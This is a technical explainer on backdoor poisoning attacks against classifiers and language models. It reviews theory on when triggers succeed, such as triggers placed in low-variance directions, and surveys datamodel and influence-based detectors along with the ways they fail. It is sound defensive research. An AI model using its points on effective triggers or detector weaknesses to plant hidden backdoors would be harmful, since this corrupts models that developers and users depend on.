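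In a toy example, every clean input is a point $(a, 0)$ with $a$ between −3 and 3, and its label is the sign of $a$. The learner considers rules of the form $\mathrm{sign}(a + cb)$, where $b$ is the second coordinate. Since $b$ is 0 for all clean inputs, $c$ doesn't affect their classification, so a backdoor can use it. The attacker takes points with negative $a$, changes $b$ to 0.5 and labels them positive. With $c=12$, the trigger adds 6 to $a$, which outweighs even $a=-3$. The rule then classifies every clean point correctly and every triggered point as positive.

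Manoj and Blum measure this kind of slack with what they call memorization capacity. It is the largest number $k$ of separate, non-empty sets of inputs $X_1,\dots,X_k$ that the family can label in every possible combination without losing accuracy on clean data. For each choice of labels $b_1,\dots,b_k$ there must be a classifier $h$ in the family with

$$h(x)=b_i \ \text{ for all } x\in X_i, \qquad \Pr_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}[h(x)=h^*(x)]=1,$$

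where $h^*$ is the true rule and $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of clean inputs. For backdoors, each set has to be one that the attacker can produce, so it consists of all inputs from the non-target class with a particular trigger added.

Their two main theorems make this capacity the dividing line. If it is at least 1, the attacker has a trigger that works. If it is 0, no attack meets their definition of success. When an attack exists, the number of poisoned examples that suffices is of the order of

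$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(V+\log\frac{1}{\beta}\right).$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor may fail, $\beta$ is the probability that the whole attack fails, and $V$ is the VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible the family of classifiers is. In this setting, the number of poisoned examples the attacker needs does not depend on the size of the clean training set, so the poisoning rate can be arbitrarily small if the clean set is large enough.

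Linear classifiers with more dimensions than the data need are especially vulnerable. If the inputs have $d$ coordinates but the clean data lie in a space of only $s$ dimensions, the capacity is at least $d-s$, and an attacker can plant that many backdoors at once. The attacker doesn't need to know which dimensions are free. Manoj (2025), in *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science*, proved that a random direction works with high probability if $d$ is at least of the order of $(s+\log(1/\beta))/\gamma^2$, where $\beta$ is the chance of failure and $\gamma$ is the distance between the true rule's boundary and the clean data. The 2021 version required $s\log(s/\beta)/\gamma^2$. For $s=100$ and $\beta=0.01$, ignoring constant factors, the newer bound is about nine times smaller.

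At the other extreme, suppose the clean data fill a solid convex region and no input can lie outside it. A linear classifier then has zero capacity, because any change to its boundary would change how it labels some clean inputs.

Spare capacity would explain why the margin on red-square images can rise while the margin on clean images does not change. But the theorems only show whether a backdoor is possible, not how strong each trigger is. They also require that triggered inputs practically never occur in clean data, so they don't cover a hat trigger if some dogs in the clean photographs already wear hats. Manoj and Blum add that their results do not automatically apply to neural networks, whose ability to generalise does not follow from VC-dimension arguments.

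Whether a small trigger works also depends on how large the learner's weights can be. In the small example, a trigger of size 0.5 needs a weight of 12, and one of size 0.05 would need 120. Manoj and Blum proved that if the learner limits the size of the weights and the trigger is small compared with the gap between the classes, no allowed classifier can fit a sufficiently poisoned training set with the required margin. Failure to fit the training set would then be a warning that it may be poisoned.

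### Directions in which clean data hardly vary

Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, asked which trigger works best. They treat a trigger as a fixed vector $\eta$ that the attacker adds to an input or to its latent representation. The attacker adds $\eta$ to each training example with probability $\rho$ and relabels the altered examples as class 0. The learner estimates the probability of class 1.

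Their first theorem bounds the error of the poisoned model. If one measures error as the absolute difference between the estimated probability and the correct one, the bounds are

$$R_{\text{clean}} \le \frac{r+q}{1-\rho}, \qquad R_{\text{trigger}} \le \frac{r+q}{\rho}.$$

The first quantity is the error on clean inputs, and the second is the error on triggered inputs, where the attacker's label counts as correct. The term $r$ is the ordinary error in learning the poisoned distribution, and for many methods it shrinks as the training set grows. The term $q$ is the probability that a clean example lies at least a quarter of the trigger's length from its class mean in the trigger's direction, taken for the class where this probability is higher. The bounds hold if the trigger is long enough, or if it is perpendicular to the line between the two class means.

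More training data does not reduce $q$. The attacker can reduce it only by choosing a longer trigger or a direction in which the clean data are less spread out. A second theorem gives lower bounds showing that the overlap harms the attack. If clean examples of class 1 are common at about one trigger's length from their mean, the model cannot get both kinds of input right, however much data it has.

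When each class has a Gaussian distribution with the same covariance, the best trigger $\eta$ of a given length points in the direction of least variance. If the standard deviation in that direction is $\sigma$, then $q$ is at most $2e^{-\|\eta\|^2/(32\sigma^2)}$, so halving $\sigma$ lets the attacker halve the trigger's length without raising this bound. If the clean data do not vary in some direction, a trigger of any size in that direction succeeds. Wang and colleagues suggest that this is why invisible triggers can work on images, which tend to occupy only a small part of the space of possible pixel values.

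For normally distributed data, the required trigger length also grows with the number of training examples $n$, in proportion to $\sqrt{\ln n}$. Going from a thousand examples to a million makes the trigger about 1.4 times as long. This is because Wang and colleagues call an attack successful only if the poisoned model's errors shrink as fast as those of a clean model. More data makes this standard stricter, but it doesn't make a fixed trigger less useful in absolute terms.

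They tested the theory on two invented classes of points in the plane, with a variance of 3 along the line between the class means and 0.5 across it. With 100 training points, a fifth of them poisoned, the error on triggered inputs was lowest when the trigger pointed across the line. This agrees with the theorem, but that direction also carries no information about the true class, so the test can't separate the two explanations. On CIFAR-10 they varied the brightness of a square patch. A pixel value of 15 out of 255 gave a success rate of 87%, and 30 gave 99%.

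Wang and colleagues' comparison of real attacks is less convincing. They found that WaNet and Qi and colleagues' two adaptive attacks changed low-variance dimensions more than BadNets did, relative to the spread in each dimension, and they take this to confirm that these attacks are more effective. Yet Guo and colleagues measured a success rate of 99% for a small patch and 51% for Adaptive-Blend at the same poisoning rate. The cover images in the adaptive attacks weaken the link between the trigger and the target class, so an attack's success doesn't depend only on the trigger's direction.

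The checkerboard trigger, which needs only 20 poisoned images, uses a pattern that is rare in photographs. Hayase and colleagues also found that the poison often lies in directions along which clean representations hardly vary. Such a direction makes a small trigger easy to learn, but it can also hide the trigger from a detector that looks for the largest variation.

Whether a larger trigger is always better depends on the learner and on what the attacker can do at test time. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) analyses linear models with a penalty on large weights, trained on data with about as many dimensions as examples. It confirms that triggers work best in directions where the data varies little. But as the trigger in the training data grows, the attack success rate peaks and then falls.

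The small example with points in the plane suggests a likely reason. A training trigger of size 0.5 needs a weight of 12 to contribute 6, but one of size 5 needs a weight of only 1.2, and a penalty on large weights pushes the learner towards the smaller weight. If the attacker can add only a trigger of size 0.5 at test time, it contributes 0.6 instead of 6. A very conspicuous trigger in training can therefore make the network less sensitive to the trigger used at test time.

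Wang and colleagues keep the poisoning rate fixed as the dataset grows and leave open what happens when the rate approaches zero. Their bound on the error for triggered inputs has $\rho$ in the denominator, so at a rate of 0.3% the bound multiplies $r+q$ by more than 300 and guarantees very little. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) derives exact results for a single artificial neuron that squares its input, about the simplest model that can learn its own features. At low poisoning rates, this neuron needs a much smaller trigger than a linear model. Estimates based on linear models can therefore understate how easily a network learns a backdoor from a few examples.

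## How can the strongest feature be found without knowing the trigger?

Anyone who knows which images have the red square can measure its strength by counting those images in each random half of the data and checking how the margin changes with the count. A defender doesn't know which images to count and can't try every possible set, since the number of ways to choose 500 images out of 50,000 has more than 1,200 digits. Khaddaj and colleagues instead estimate how much each training image affects the network's output on each of the others, then look for a group of images that affect one another unusually strongly.

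### Datamodels

The estimates come from datamodels, which Ilyas, Park and colleagues introduced in *Datamodels* (2022). A datamodel is a linear function that predicts a network's output on one fixed example from the list of examples in its training set. It uses only their presence or absence, and ignores what they look like. Fitting a datamodel for an image $z$ takes three steps:

1. Draw a random half of the training set, train a network on it and record the margin on $z$.
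2. Repeat this with many other random halves.
3. Give every training image $i$ a weight $w_z[i]$, chosen so that the weights of the images in each half add up as closely as possible to the margin recorded for that half.

If $S'$ is a random half, the result is

$$\mathbb{E}[f(z;S')] \approx \sum_{i\in S'} w_z[i],$$

where the average is over the randomness of training. A weight of 0.02 means that the margin on $z$ is about 0.02 higher when image $i$ is in the training set.

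With $m$ random halves $S_1,\dots,S_m$, the weights are the solution of

$$\min_w\ \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\Big(\sum_{i\in S_j} w[i]-f(z;S_j)\Big)^2+\lambda\sum_i |w[i]|.$$

The last term pushes an image's weight to zero if the image has little effect. If $z$ is a training image, the fit uses only the halves that don't contain it, so the weight of $z$ on itself is zero.

All the datamodels use the same pool of networks, because every network can run on every image. For CIFAR-10, this gives 50,000 datamodels with 50,000 weights each, or 2.5 billion weights in total.

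Linear datamodels are surprisingly accurate, given that neural network training is highly nonlinear. Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 networks on random halves of CIFAR-10. On new random halves, the datamodels' predictions had a correlation of more than 0.99 with the actual average margins. The weights also reflect cause and effect. For half of the test images, deleting fewer than 200 training images chosen using the weights made networks misclassify that test image.

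A straight line probably fits the margin well partly because random halves of the training data are so alike. If 500 images have a red square, almost every half contains between 215 and 285 of them. The margin may curve strongly between 0 and 500 red squares, but it is close to straight between 215 and 285.

### From weights to strength

Khaddaj and colleagues' first lemma shows how to compute a feature's strength from these weights. Suppose $p$ of the $n$ training examples have the feature and each random subset contains a fraction $\alpha$ of the data, so that a typical subset has $\alpha p$ such examples. The feature's strength is the change in the margin when a subset has $\alpha p+1$ such examples instead.

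All subsets have the same size, so an extra example with the feature takes the place of one without it. Each of the $p$ examples with the feature becomes more likely to be in the subset, by $1/p$, and each of the others becomes less likely, by $1/(n-p)$. According to the datamodel, the margin on $z$ therefore changes by

$$\frac{1}{p}\sum_{i\in\Phi(S)} w_z[i]\;-\;\frac{1}{n-p}\sum_{i\notin\Phi(S)} w_z[i].$$

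This is the average weight of the examples with the feature minus the average weight of all the others. Averaging it over every $z$ that has the feature gives an estimate $\hat s_\phi$ of the strength, and Lemma 1 bounds the error:

$$\big|s_\phi(\alpha p)-\hat s_\phi\big|\le C\,\varepsilon^{1/2}\,n^{1/4}.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is an upper bound on the mean squared error of the datamodels, and $C$ is a constant.

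The factor $n^{1/4}$, about 15 for CIFAR-10, allows for a worst case. The bound $\varepsilon$ applies to the error averaged over all random subsets, but the feature's strength depends only on subsets with exactly $\alpha p$ or $\alpha p+1$ examples of the feature. These may be as rare as one in $\sqrt{n}$, up to a constant. If all the error came from them, their mean squared error would be about $\sqrt{n}$ times the average, and taking the square root gives $n^{1/4}$.

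Khaddaj and colleagues also found in experiments that, for poisoned images, the strength estimated from the weights increased with the strength measured directly by counting poisoned images in each subset.

### When the poisoned set is the best answer

A defender can compute $\hat s_\phi$ for any set of $p$ images without knowing what, if anything, they have in common. A defender who knew $p$ could in principle compute it for every such set and choose the set with the highest value. Lemma 2 gives a condition under which this is exactly the set of poisoned images.

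Suppose the trigger is stronger than every other feature with equal support by at least $\delta$. The estimate for the poisoned set can be too low by at most the error in Lemma 1, and the estimate for a rival set can be too high by at most the same amount. The poisoned set therefore has the highest estimate, with no ties, if

$$\delta > 2C\,\varepsilon^{1/2}\,n^{1/4}.$$

The paper's own condition has an extra factor of $p$ on the right-hand side because the proof sums strengths over $p$ examples. The trigger's advantage adds up in the same way, so the factor cancels if $\delta$ is the gap in average strength.

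Even without this factor, real datamodels are unlikely to meet the condition. In the invented example with 100 red squares, $\delta$ could be at most about 0.004, because a set of 99 poisoned images and one clean horse also counts as a feature. If $C$ is 1, the typical error of the datamodels would have to be below 0.00014, on margins that range over several units. But finding that set instead would do a defender little harm, since it contains 99 of the 100 poisoned images. The lemma is much more useful as a reason to maximise this quantity than as a guarantee.

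Written as a single formula, the problem becomes a search for a block of large numbers in a table. Let $\mathbf{W}$ be the matrix whose column $z$ holds the weights $w_z$, and let $v$ be a list of $n$ zeros and ones that marks the chosen images with ones. After multiplying by a constant that depends only on $n$ and $p$, the task is to maximise

$$v^\top\Big(\mathbf{W}-\mathrm{diag}\big(\tfrac{p}{n}\,\mathbb{1}^\top\mathbf{W}\big)\Big)v$$

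over all $v$ with exactly $p$ ones, where $\mathbb{1}$ is a list of $n$ ones. The first part, $v^\top\mathbf{W}v$, adds up the weights of the chosen images on one another, which form a submatrix of $\mathbf{W}$. The second part subtracts, for each chosen image, a fraction $p/n$ of the total weight that all training images have on it. A randomly chosen set of $p$ images would have about that much weight on it anyway. The objective is thus the effect that the chosen images have on one another beyond what one would expect from a random set.

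### A case with five examples

A small case has five training examples and a set size of 2. Examples 1 and 2 are poisoned, and each has a weight of 0.8 on the other. Examples 3 and 4 share a natural feature and have a weight of 0.3 on each other. All other weights are zero, so example 5 has no effect.

For the poisoned pair, the submatrix entries add up to $0.8+0.8=1.6$. The total weight on each of the two examples is 0.8, and $p/n$ is $2/5$, so the correction is $0.4\times(0.8+0.8)=0.64$ and the objective is $1.6-0.64=0.96$. The same calculation gives the objective for the other pairs.

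| Chosen pair | Weights within the pair | Correction | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 (poisoned) | 1.6 | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| 3 and 4 (natural feature) | 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| 5 with 3 or 4 | 0 | 0.12 | −0.12 |
| 5 with 1 or 2 | 0 | 0.32 | −0.32 |
| One poisoned, one natural | 0 | 0.44 | −0.44 |

The poisoned pair ranks first, and the formula from Lemma 1 gives the same order, with an estimated strength of 0.4 for the trigger and 0.15 for the natural feature. These estimates are half the mutual weights because each average includes an example's zero weight on itself. That zero makes almost no difference in a set of hundreds of examples.

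### The search

With 50,000 images there are far too many sets to compare, and no known method solves this kind of problem quickly in general. Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, took several days on a simplified version of it. The defender also doesn't know $p$. Khaddaj and colleagues therefore use an approximate search:

1. Choose a set size $k$ from ten candidates: 10, 20, 40 and so on, doubling up to 5,120.
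2. Start with $k$ randomly chosen images.
3. Among all swaps of a chosen image for one outside the set, make the one that raises the objective most. Repeat until no swap raises it.
4. Do this 1,000 times for each size, which gives 10,000 sets in total.
5. Give each image $1/k$ points for every set of size $k$ that contains it.
6. Delete the 10% of images with the highest scores and train a new network on the rest.

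The five-example case shows why one run isn't enough. If the search starts from examples 3 and 5, the only swap that raises the objective replaces example 5 with example 4. The search then stops at examples 3 and 4, the natural pair, because any single swap from there lowers the objective and reaching the poisoned pair would mean replacing both examples at once. Of the ten possible starting pairs, seven lead to the poisoned pair and three to the natural one. In 1,000 random runs, examples 1 and 2 would get about 350 points each, examples 3 and 4 about 150 each, and example 5 none.

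Dividing by $k$ makes the points from each set add up to one, whatever the set's size. Without the division, the 1,000 sets of 5,120 images would largely determine the scores.

### The eight experiments

Khaddaj and colleagues tested the detector on eight attacks on CIFAR-10. For each attack, they trained 100,000 ResNet-9s, which are small networks designed for fast training. The triggers included a single black pixel, a 3×3-pixel black square and a three-part pattern. Each image poisoned with the three-part pattern had only one part during training, while test images had all three.

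Experiments 1 to 4 are dirty-label attacks, and experiments 5 to 8 are clean-label attacks. Of the clean-label attacks, only experiments 5 and 6 also alter the images to make them harder to recognise, as Turner, Tsipras and Mądry proposed. The table gives the share of triggered test images that the network assigned to their true class. ISPL stands for inverse self-paced learning, a defence by Jin and colleagues, who assume that poisoned examples don't help the network classify clean ones. Khaddaj and colleagues give no SPECTRE results for experiments 2 and 4.

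| Experiment | Poisoning rate | No defence | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | SPECTRE | ISPL | Strongest-feature detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Dirty-label | 1.5% | 19.90% | 19.68% | 30.99% | 20.17% | 86.15% | 85.06% |
| 2. Dirty-label | 5% | 12.92% | 12.93% | 13.63% | – | 85.82% | 83.13% |
| 3. Dirty-label | 1.5% | 49.57% | 48.85% | 78.22% | 45.32% | 85.57% | 84.11% |
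| 4. Dirty-label | 5% | 10.67% | 10.82% | 13.33% | – | 85.18% | 83.72% |
| 5. Clean-label, altered | 1.5% | 75.58% | 82.83% | 85.41% | 80.65% | 85.89% | 83.72% |
| 6. Clean-label, altered | 5% | 41.89% | 51.05% | 85.60% | 51.18% | 86.11% | 84.79% |
| 7. Clean-label, unaltered | 5% | 71.68% | 73.28% | 82.70% | 76.97% | 82.31% | 84.02% |
| 8. Clean-label, unaltered | 10% | 52.08% | 56.78% | 71.93% | 52.27% | 71.27% | 84.66% |

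The detector worked in all eight cases. Accuracy on triggered images rose to between 83% and 85%, less than one percentage point below the same network's accuracy on clean images or even level with it. The attack success rate fell to 3.6% or less. (Experiment 2 needed smaller random subsets and the deletion of 20% of the data.)

Inverse self-paced learning did slightly better than the strongest-feature detector in the first six experiments, by one to three points. It also lost at most 0.9 points of clean accuracy, while the detector lost between 1.6 and 3.3. It fell behind in experiment 7 and clearly failed in experiment 8, where the attack still succeeded 26% of the time, compared with 3.4% for the detector. The case for the detector, which needs more computation, therefore rests largely on one attack, a clean-label attack with many poisoned images and no alterations.

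Some of the other attacks were too weak to show much about how well the defence works. Without any defence, the attack in experiment 5 succeeded on only 15.7% of triggered images and the one in experiment 7 on 26.1%.

The poor results of the older defences are also hard to reconcile with other work. SPECTRE made almost no difference in experiment 1, yet Qi and colleagues found that it removed at least 96% of the poisoned data in six standard attacks, and Hayase and colleagues had used it successfully against single-pixel triggers. The network design, the number of poisoned images or the settings may explain the difference, but the comparison could understate how effective these defences are.

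The size of the attacks is also uncertain. If the poisoning rates are shares of the whole training set, the 10% in experiment 8 is 5,000 images, which is every image in the target class. The network would then never have seen that class without the trigger, and would probably do badly on ordinary test images of the class. But its clean accuracy was about 87%, as high as in the other experiments. So the rates are more likely to be shares of the target class, in which case 10% means 500 images and 1.5% means 75. That would also fit the published curve for the red square, which seems to come from an attack with about 75 poisoned images.

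On this reading, the detector deletes 5,000 images to remove as few as 75 poisoned ones, which helps explain the loss of clean accuracy. It would delete just as many from a dataset with no poison, a case the experiments don't cover.

### Was the trigger really the strongest feature?

Two further tests measure how well the method ranks poisoned images above clean ones. The first ranks each training image by the average weight that the poisoned images have on it, minus the average weight of all the others. A defender could not run this test because it requires knowing which images are poisoned. The second ranks the images by their scores from the search, which a defender can compute.

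| Experiment | AUROC with the true poisoned set | AUROC of the usable score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 94.3% |
| 2 | 60.9% | 92.3% |
| 3 | 98.0% | 74.4% |
| 4 | 97.7% | 80.2% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 93.4% |
| 6 | 99.9% | 93.2% |
| 7 | 97.0% | 91.1% |
| 8 | 98.3% | 95.5% |

In experiment 2, random halves give 60.9%, and smaller subsets raise this to 99.3%. The usable score in the same row is based on the smaller subsets.

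The first column shows that poisoned images affect one another more than they affect clean images. Khaddaj and colleagues take this as evidence that the strongest-feature assumption holds. But the assumption is that no other group of the same size has a stronger effect on its own members, and this test computes the effect of only one group.

In the five-example case, raising the mutual weight of examples 3 and 4 from 0.3 to 2.0 makes the natural feature much stronger than the trigger, with an objective of 2.4 against 0.96, so the assumption is false. The first test still gives 0.4 for both poisoned examples, about −0.67 for examples 3 and 4, and 0 for example 5, so its AUROC is 100%.

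The usable score responds to competing features because the search can find them. With the larger weight, seven of the ten starting pairs lead to the natural pair, and examples 3 and 4 get the highest scores. On a real dataset, though, a high AUROC doesn't prove that the backdoor is the strongest feature. With 500 poisoned images among 50,000, another 500 clean images could rank above every poisoned one and the AUROC would still be 99%. A search that often gets stuck also can't rule out a stronger feature.

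The defence can succeed even if the backdoor isn't the strongest feature. It deletes 5,000 images, or 10% of the training set, so it can remove the poisoned images along with those that carry several stronger natural features, as long as they all fit within that 10%. The good results are therefore better evidence that triggers are among the strongest features than that they are the strongest.

The search loses a lot of information in some cases. In experiment 3, someone who knows the poisoned set can use the weights to separate poisoned and clean images almost perfectly, but the score available without that knowledge ranks a clean image above a poisoned one about a quarter of the time. Much of the poison may therefore have survived the deletion. The attack's success rate still fell from 50.5% to 1.2%, perhaps because the attack was only half effective to begin with and could not work with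 many fewer images.

### What 100,000 networks cost

Each ResNet-9 takes about 40 seconds to train. With 16 V100 graphics processors, each training three networks at a time, Khaddaj and colleagues needed roughly a day per experiment. This is practical for a research group working on CIFAR-10. If each network took an hour to train, the same procedure would take more than 11 years on one processor, and the largest models would take far longer.

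According to *TRAK* (2023), methods that retrain on many subsets predict the effect of training data well but require training thousands or tens of thousands of networks, while faster methods are much less accurate. The strongest-feature detector could be practical for larger models only if a fast method can supply good enough weights.

### Cheaper estimates of influence

Influence functions, an older tool from statistics, need only one trained network. The estimated effect of training example $i$ on the network's score for the label of $z$ is

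$$I(i,z)=-\nabla F(z)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell(i).$$

Here $\ell(i)$ is the loss on example $i$, $F(z)$ is the score, both gradients are with respect to the network's parameters, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. The product $-H^{-1}\nabla\ell(i)$ estimates how the trained parameters would shift if example $i$ counted slightly more, and multiplying that shift by $\nabla F(z)$ gives the estimated change in the score.

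In *A General Framework for Defending Against Backdoor Attacks via Influence Graph*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2021) used this formula in a detector that closely resembles the later one. They reasoned that poisoned examples all teach the network one specific pattern and should therefore influence one another more than clean examples do. Their method computes the influence between every pair of training examples and looks for the group with the highest average influence among its members. A greedy search starts with the pair that has the highest influence and adds one example at a time.

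Like the detector built on datamodels, this method needs no triggered test example. It needs the number of poisoned examples, which Sun and colleagues either assume is known or tune. It also lacks the correction for examples that respond strongly to all training data. Sun and colleagues report that it worked on image classification, text classification and machine translation, and that its advantage over other defences was clearest when the trigger was subtle.

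The main weakness of this approach is that influence functions can be inaccurate. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) shows that they tend to underestimate the effect of removing examples when a model has about as many parameters as training examples, or more, even in logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers. Rubinstein and Hopkins also constructed poisoning attacks that evade detectors based on ordinary influence functions. Their rescaled version detects these attacks and takes only slightly more computation.

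TRAK is another method, about as fast as the gradient-based ones but more accurate. It treats the network's output as linear in the parameters, estimates the effect of leaving out each example without retraining, and compresses the gradients by random projection. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) analyses the error from each step. The linear approximation causes a substantial error but still separates very influential examples from unimportant ones. Compressing the gradients too far can hide influential examples altogether. The formal results apply to models with fewer parameters than training examples, which excludes most neural networks.

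Newer methods are much more accurate, at least for small changes to the data. *MAGIC* (2025) predicts a network's output almost perfectly after a random 1% of the training set is removed, and slightly less well after 20% is removed. Older methods often score below 0.4 on the same measure, where 1 is perfect.

Even perfect predictions of this kind might not substitute for datamodels. They describe how the output changes close to the full dataset, whereas datamodels fitted on random halves describe how it changes when about half of the poison is present. In the invented red-square example, another poisoned image adds 0.2 to the margin when there are 50, but only about 0.08 on average when there are between 75 and 99. So a trigger the network has fully learned could look weak near the full dataset. Influence functions have the same drawback, because they also start from a network trained on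 all the data.

### Starting from a known triggered example

Most recent work that uses influence to find poisoned data starts from an input on which the backdoor has already worked. The defender then needs only each training example's influence on that input, and doesn't have to search for a group among billions of pairs. This is much easier, but it helps only after someone has noticed the attack.

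*Delta-Influence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports that TRAK and a leading version of influence functions often fail to identify the training images responsible for a backdoor. Its own method gives a triggered test image a random label, blurs, rotates or recolours it, and measures how each training image's influence on it changes. The influence of poisoned training images consistently drops, while that of clean images shows no clear trend. The method classes a training image as poisoned if its influence drops sharply under enough of these changes.

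*A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) also found that influence-based methods had trouble with a seemingly simple experiment, which used a different trigger for each class and 50 poisoned images per class. The attack succeeded almost every time. The paper's own method retrieved nearly all the relevant poisoned images.

For language models, the results depend heavily on the method. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) used 5,000 training examples, 5% of which had the trigger "TY" at the start of the instruction and a response with altered sentiment. Starting from a prompt that set off the backdoor, its method found the poisoned examples with nearly 100% precision, while gradient-based methods did poorly.

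Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* that some of these failures come from measuring the wrong output. They trained Qwen3-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters, on science questions, some of which had a trigger and a wrong answer. TracIn, which compares the gradients of two examples at several points during training, reached an AUROC of 96.6% when it measured the effect on the score of the wrong answer, 87.9% with the loss on the whole response, and 48.8%, no better than chance, with the loss on the explanation alone. TRAK did not get above 52.2% with any of the four outputs they tried.

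Deleting the 10% of examples that the best version of TracIn ranked highest lowered the attack success rate from 80.9% to about 5%. But to choose the right output, the defender must know which part of the response the attacker changed. Khaddaj and colleagues avoid this problem in image classification by using the margin for each image's label in the dataset, because a poisoned image already has the label the attacker wants.

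Influence can also help a defender who has no training data. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) measures how strongly a new input is connected to a small set of trusted examples. The method makes many small random changes to the network's parameters and checks whether the losses on the new input and on the trusted examples rise and fall together. The connection is weak for a triggered input, because the network reaches its answer in a different way than it does for the trusted examples. The method detects the trigger when someone uses it, but does not identify the poisoned training examples.

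None of these later works runs Khaddaj and colleagues' search with weights that need less computation. For large models, some researchers have dropped pairwise effects. *GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines the gradient of each training example separately and finds that the gradients of poisoned examples are spread more evenly over many directions. For a seven-billion-parameter model, this takes 20 to 50 milliseconds per example, so 100,000 examples would take about half an hour to an hour and a half. The method needs neither a triggered example nor an estimate of the amount of poison, but it relies on a different assumption, since an example's own gradient doesn't show how strongly that example affects the others.

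## What happens when the backdoor is not the strongest feature?

The detector of Khaddaj and colleagues deletes a tenth of the training set, so it can remove the poison even if a few natural features are stronger than the trigger. It fails if the poisoned images rank too low to be in that tenth. An attacker can cause this deliberately, but the defender's settings or the clean data can also cause it.

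### More poison than the subsets can show

Khaddaj and colleagues found that their own assumption did not hold in experiment 2, a dirty-label attack with a poisoning rate of 5%. They trained networks on random halves of the data, and the margin on poisoned images stayed the same however many poisoned images a half contained. Even the halves with the fewest poisoned images had enough to teach the network the trigger fully. Because one more poisoned image changed nothing, the backdoor's measured strength was essentially zero, although the attack succeeded on 96.4% of triggered test images. Ranking the training images by how strongly the true poisoned set affects them gave an AUROC of only 60.9%.

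If the 5% refers to the target class, the dataset has 250 poisoned images, and almost every random half contains between 100 and 150 of them. The steep part of the curve lies below that range, so it could not appear in the results from the 100,000 networks. Khaddaj and colleagues then trained new networks on random 30% subsets of the data, which would contain about 75 poisoned images. The trigger was much stronger at this subset size, and the AUROC rose to 99.34%.

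A defender could not have discovered the problem in the same way, because the AUROC and the plot of the margin against the number of poisoned images both require knowing which images are poisoned. Even a defender who knew the size of the attack would not have had a reliable warning. Experiment 4 had the same poisoning rate, a different trigger and a higher attack success rate (99.2%), yet random halves gave an AUROC of 97.7%. Khaddaj and colleagues also deleted 20% of the data in experiment 2 because it had more poison, but they deleted only 10% in experiment 4 and only 10% in experiment 8, which had twice the poisoning rate.

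A defender can repeat the procedure with subsets of several sizes. In a successful dirty-label attack, the margin on poisoned images must rise somewhere between training on none of the poison and training on all of it, so the trigger must show some strength at some subset size. Each size requires training another 100,000 networks.

Deciding which subset size to trust is harder. Natural features also tend to gain strength in smaller subsets, because an example matters more when there are fewer like it. The invented horses seen from behind have a strength of 0.01 at 50 examples, but 0.024 on average over the first 25. So a group of images is not necessarily poisoned just because their mutual influence grows as the subsets shrink. Smaller subsets can also miss a small attack. If the dataset has 75 poisoned images, a 30% subset contains about 22, which may be too few for the network to start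 learning the trigger. A defender who knows nothing about the attack would have to delete or look through the top-ranked images at every subset size.

### Natural features that outrank the trigger

In the case with five training examples, suppose that the natural pair has a mutual weight of 1.0 instead of 0.3. The weights within that pair add up to 2.0, the correction is $0.4 \times 2.0 = 0.8$, and the objective is 1.2, compared with 0.96 for the poisoned pair. A defender who deletes the pair with the highest objective removes two clean examples and keeps both poisoned ones, which raises the poisoned share of the data from two fifths to two thirds.

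In real data, the groups most at risk are small, differ from the rest of their class, and contain examples that greatly help the network classify one another. A rare dog breed, which Khaddaj and colleagues give as an example of a strong feature, fits this description. They object to defences with a guarantee because many features that matter for accuracy are rare. The same objection applies to their own detector, because photographs of a rare breed, like photographs with a trigger, can strongly affect how the network classifies others of their kind.

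Average accuracy is a poor measure of this harm. If 100 of 50,000 training images show horses from behind, about 20 of 10,000 test images should too. A network that got all 20 wrong would lose only 0.2 percentage points of accuracy. The detector reduced accuracy by 1.6 to 3.3 points in the eight experiments, but Khaddaj and colleagues do not break this down by class or subgroup, so it isn't clear whether rare groups lost more than common ones.

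The problem is clearest in a dataset with no poison, where every image the detector deletes is clean. The defender could not tell this from the overall level of the scores. The search produces 10,000 sets, and each adds one point in total to the scores, so the average is 0.2 per image whether or not the data contain poison. The objective values that the search reaches might be more informative, since a planted trigger could make them unusually high, but the defender would need to know how high they get on clean data of the same kind. Khaddaj and colleagues do not report a run on unpoisoned CIFAR-10, which would have provided those values and shown which natural features score highest.

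### Several backdoors at once

A dataset collected from the web can have more than one attacker, and a single attacker can plant several triggers. If two triggers have equally many poisoned images, at most one of them can be stronger than every other feature that appears in that many images, so the strongest-feature assumption is false for at least one of them. The detector can still work, because its search starts from thousands of random sets and can end at several groups, one for each trigger.

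In *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks*, Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues (2024) planted seven backdoors in CIFAR-10, each with its own target class. The triggers were a small patch, a single pixel, random noise, a dimple pattern, wavy stripes, a high-frequency pattern and the optimised trigger of the Narcissus attack. Narcissus used only 25 images, and no image carried two triggers. Together, the seven attacks poisoned about 8% of the dataset. In a dataset of German traffic signs, they planted six backdoors and poisoned about 10% of the data.

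The networks learned all the triggers to some degree, with success rates from 35% to nearly 100% on CIFAR-10, and lost less than one percentage point of clean accuracy. A trigger's effect depends on what else is in the dataset. On the traffic signs, the single-pixel attack succeeded 1% of the time alone and 93% of the time alongside the other five. Alex and colleagues suspect that the patch, which was in the same corner, taught the network to attend to that corner. On CIFAR-10, the single-pixel attack's success rate fell from 67% alone to 35% with the others.

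The table gives the average attack success rate after each defence, first with one attack per dataset and then with all of them together.

| Defence | CIFAR-10, one attack | CIFAR-10, all seven | Traffic signs, one attack | Traffic signs, all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.2% | 81.1% | 74.4% | 89.2% |
| Neural Cleanse | 55.6% | 81.1% | 9.7% | 89.2% |
| Activation clustering | 66.3% | 83.2% | 59.5% | 88.8% |
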